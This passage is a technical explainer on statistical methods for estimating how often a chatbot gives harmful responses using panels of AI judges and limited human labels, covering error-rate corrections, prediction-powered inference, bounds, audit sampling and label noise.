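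When harmful responses are rare, a small random sample will often contain none, and the judge that flags least will then look best. The sample should include a reasonable number of harmful responses, and the evaluator should score sensitivity and specificity separately. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of the two, which doesn't change with prevalence.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for cases where there is no agreed correct label. The test uses at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 random items. It leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the AI judge match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it does as well as at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost.

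When harm is rare, a judge that labels every response safe could do well on this test because it would match the annotators on nearly every item. Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for imbalanced labels. The test also can't detect mistakes that the annotators and the judge share.

### Correcting the rate of harm

An evaluator who only wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful responses doesn't need every label to be right. As before, a judge with sensitivity α and specificity β flags a share f = (1 − β) + (α + β − 1)θ of responses, where θ is the true rate of harm. Solving for θ gives

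θ = (f + β − 1)/(α + β − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 30% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25/0.85, or 29.4%.

The same formula works for a panel if α and β are the sensitivity and specificity of its final verdict, measured directly on labelled responses. The correlation between the judges' errors then doesn't matter, because the measured error rates already include its effect. An evaluator who calculated the panel's error rates from its members' error rates would again have to assume that the judges' errors are independent.

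When harm is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated specificity. If the same judge flags 6% of responses, the corrected rate is 1.2%. That rate would be zero if the judge's specificity were 94%, and 2.3% if it were 96%. With 100 labelled safe responses, the standard error of the estimated specificity is about 2 points, which is too large to distinguish these cases.

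Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It is based on the variance

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)²β(1 − β)/m₀ + θ²α(1 − α)/m₁] / (α + β − 1)²,

where the judge has labelled n responses, and people have labelled m₀ safe and m₁ harmful ones. The interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate count, which makes it more reliable in small samples.

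In the example with a 30% flag rate, suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses and people label 100 safe and 100 harmful ones. The 95% interval for the rate of harm is then about 24% to 33%. Running the judge on a million more responses would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Splitting those labels differently helps a little. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling about (1/f − 1)√κ times as many safe responses (m₀) as harmful ones (m₁), where κ is the judge's false-alarm rate divided by its miss rate. Here that means about 125 safe responses and 75 harmful ones. When harmful responses are rare, the best split is almost entirely safe responses, but an evaluator needs harmful ones to measure sensitivity.

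For the same reason, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy isn't always the best for estimating a rate. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a higher balanced accuracy than one with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. But if 1% of responses are harmful, the second judge's corrected rate has a standard error just over a third as large as the first's, with the same number of labels.

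It can even be better to ignore the judge and use the human labels directly. With unlimited judge verdicts and a large random sample of human labels, Lee and colleagues show that a judge with sensitivity and specificity both equal to q improves precision only if θ is within

√(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

of one half. For q = 0.95, that means a rate of harm between about 6% and 94%. A rate of 1% requires a judge with q just above 99%. None of the seven judges that they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

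### Bounds from minimum error rates

Sometimes an evaluator knows only that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. Chen and colleagues, who showed that votes alone leave the rate of harm completely undetermined, prove that these two minimum values are enough to bound it:

(f + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ f/a.

The upper bound holds because the judge flags at least a fraction a of the harmful responses, so f is at least aθ. For the lower bound, the judge can flag at most all the harmful responses and a fraction 1 − b of the safe ones, so f is at most θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), which rearranges to the bound. With a 30% flag rate, a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, the rate of harm is between 26.3% and 33.3%, regardless of how the judges' errors depend on one another.

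Chen and colleagues illustrated the bounds with their 1,000 toxicity items, 65.0% of which were toxic. Sensitivity and specificity were 79.5% and 87.1% for GPT-4, 66.2% and 84.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, and 34.5% and 86.3% for Claude-2. The table gives the bounds on the toxicity rate in percent.

| Information used | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | 49.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 39.1 | 73.0 |
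| Claude-2 only | 15.6 | 78.9 |
| All three, each model's votes recorded | 49.7 | 70.7 |
| All three, only the number of flags recorded | 34.8 | 73.1 |
| All three, allowing for uncertainty in the error rates | 46.8 | 74.4 |

All the bounds contain the true rate, but this is a weak test because the error rates came from the same 1,000 items. Adding the two weaker models to GPT-4 didn't narrow the range, even when Chen and colleagues used the frequency of every combination of votes. Discarding the models' identities nearly doubled the range's width. For another 28,194 items, only the number of flags was available, and the bounds were 55.4% and 100%. Evaluators should therefore store each judge's vote, even if they plan to report only the majority.

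### How many labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator has people label a random sample of n responses, measures how far the judge's flag rate is from theirs, and applies the difference to the judge's flag rate on the N unlabelled responses:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Jⱼ).

Suppose the judge flags 30% of 10,000 unlabelled responses as harmful. In a random sample of 200 other responses, the judge flags 56 and people label 50 as harmful. The judge's count in the sample is too high by 6 out of 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is 27%.

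PPI needs no assumption about the judges' errors. J can be a majority vote or a Dawid-Skene label, even one based on a false assumption of independence, and the estimate is still unbiased if the human-labeled items are a random sample. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by averaging the PPI estimate with the human-only estimate and giving the judge less weight if its verdicts are uninformative.

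Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

however many responses the judge labels. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

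In a safety evaluation, success means giving a safe response, so if a chatbot is safe 99% of the time, the limit applies to every judge that agrees with people between 50% and 99% of the time. A judge may save far fewer than half of the human labels. At 1% prevalence, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a ρ² of only about 0.10, so 1,000 human labels plus the judge are equivalent to about 1,115 human labels alone. Most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and human labels are needed to find out how many.

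The proof covers two-valued labels, random sampling and unbiased estimates that use only the labels, not the text of the responses. A judge can save more human labels if its error rate is far below the chatbot's rate of harmful responses. Dorner and colleagues show that when the error rate is a tenth of the harmful-response rate, the limit on the savings factor rises from 2 to 20. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities helped somewhat.

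The limit also applies to panels of AI judges. A better way of combining their votes can reduce the number of human labels needed only by raising the correlation between the panel's verdicts and the truth. If Dawid-Skene improves accuracy by a few points, it is therefore unlikely to remove the need for human labels.

### Sampling for an audit

An audit needs to include unanimous verdicts, because reviewing only split votes misses the errors that all the judges share. In Chen and colleagues' data, the three models unanimously passed 34.8% of the items, and about 27% of those were toxic.

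One design divides the responses by the panel's votes, samples every group, and records the probability of selecting each response. Suppose a panel has labelled 10,000 responses and people check 600 of them:

| Panel's verdict | Responses | Checked | Harmful among those checked | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pass | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 |
| Split | 800 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
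| Unanimous flag | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |

If pᵢ is the probability of selecting response i, the estimated rate of harm is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ/pᵢ,

where N is now the total number of responses and the sum covers the ones that people checked. Each checked response with a unanimous pass counts 30 times, each with a split vote 4 times, and each with a unanimous flag twice. The estimate is 410 harmful responses, or 4.1%. Without the weights, the audit would suggest a rate of 123/600, or 20.5%. Without the unanimous passes, it would miss 90 of the 410 harmful responses.

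About 86% of the variance in this estimate comes from the unanimous passes, because only three of the 300 responses were harmful. Finding none would not have proved the group safe, since zero out of 300 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 1%, or 90 harmful responses in a group of 9,000.

Evaluators can oversample rare harms in the same way, for example by giving responses to weapons questions a higher chance of selection. Egami and Shin note that methods based on human labels allow unequal sampling probabilities as long as the researcher controls the sampling. Every response needs some chance of selection. If an evaluator samples only responses that contain certain keywords, weighting cannot account for harmful responses that lack those keywords.

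### Testing whether errors are dependent

An evaluator who has human-labelled responses can measure the dependence between judges directly by calculating the correlation between their votes separately for harmful and safe responses, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

This test detects correlation more reliably when there are more harmful responses. The earlier pair of judges, which each miss 20 of 100 harmful responses, would share about 4 misses if their errors were independent and about 10 if the errors had a correlation of 0.4. That difference is usually detectable. With 20 harmful responses, the expected numbers are 0.8 and 2.1, which are too close to tell apart reliably.

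At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 10,000 labels to include 100 harmful responses. Checking only responses that at least one judge flagged would require far fewer labels, but it would exclude every shared miss and make the judges' misses look negatively correlated. The audit design above avoids this if the evaluator applies the same weights when calculating the correlation. The estimate can still be imprecise, since each shared miss in that example represents 30 responses.

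Another option is to write deliberately harmful responses and see which judges miss them. This is an easy way to get harmful examples, but the mistakes the judges share on them may differ from the mistakes they share on a chatbot's actual responses.

### When the labelled sample differs from the target

Evaluators often reuse an old labelled set. Suppose half of the responses in that set are harmful, compared with 10% of the new responses, and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both. The judge flags 13.5% of the new responses. It flagged 47.5% of the old set, 2.5 points below the true rate, so PPI adds 2.5 points and estimates 16% for the new data. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity gives the true rate of 10%.

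Lee and colleagues prefer that correction because it remains valid when prevalence changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI doesn't assume stable error rates, but it requires the labelled responses to represent the new data. If a new chatbot writes in a different style, both methods can fail unless the evaluator collects new labels.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much judges' error rates changed between marking answers from Gemma 3 12B and from Qwen2.5 7B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

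| Subject and judge | Answers by Gemma 3 | Answers by Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, when the two models shared one set of labels, the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, most of all for weak judges. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

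An evaluator comparing chatbots therefore needs some human labels for each of them, at least until there is good evidence that the judge has similar error rates on all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that if error rates vary with something observable, such as length or topic, the evaluator should group outputs by that feature, correct each group separately, and then combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes a stratified estimator for judges whose accuracy varies across types of output.

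### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections estimate the rate that the human labels would give, even if those labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and people recognize all of them but also mark 2% of the safe ones as harmful. They would label 298 responses harmful, almost three times the true number. Measured against those labels, a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 34%, and PPI would raise its accurate 1% estimate to 3%. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 3%.

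Errors of this size are realistic. Three human annotators had sensitivities of 79% to 86% and specificities of 80% to 93% when compared with the expert-reviewed toxicity labels in Chen and colleagues' data. GPT-4's error rates were similar. An evaluator who used one of these annotators as the reference would count many of the annotator's mistakes as GPT-4's, and would miss any mistakes the two shared.

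When harm is rare, a second review of every response the first annotator marked harmful takes fairly little work and removes many false alarms. Finding harm the first annotator missed also requires a second review of some responses marked safe. If reviewers disagree because they apply different standards, as Afrasyab's two clinicians did, an evaluator can report a separate rate for each standard. Averaging their labels would produce a rate that matches neither standard.
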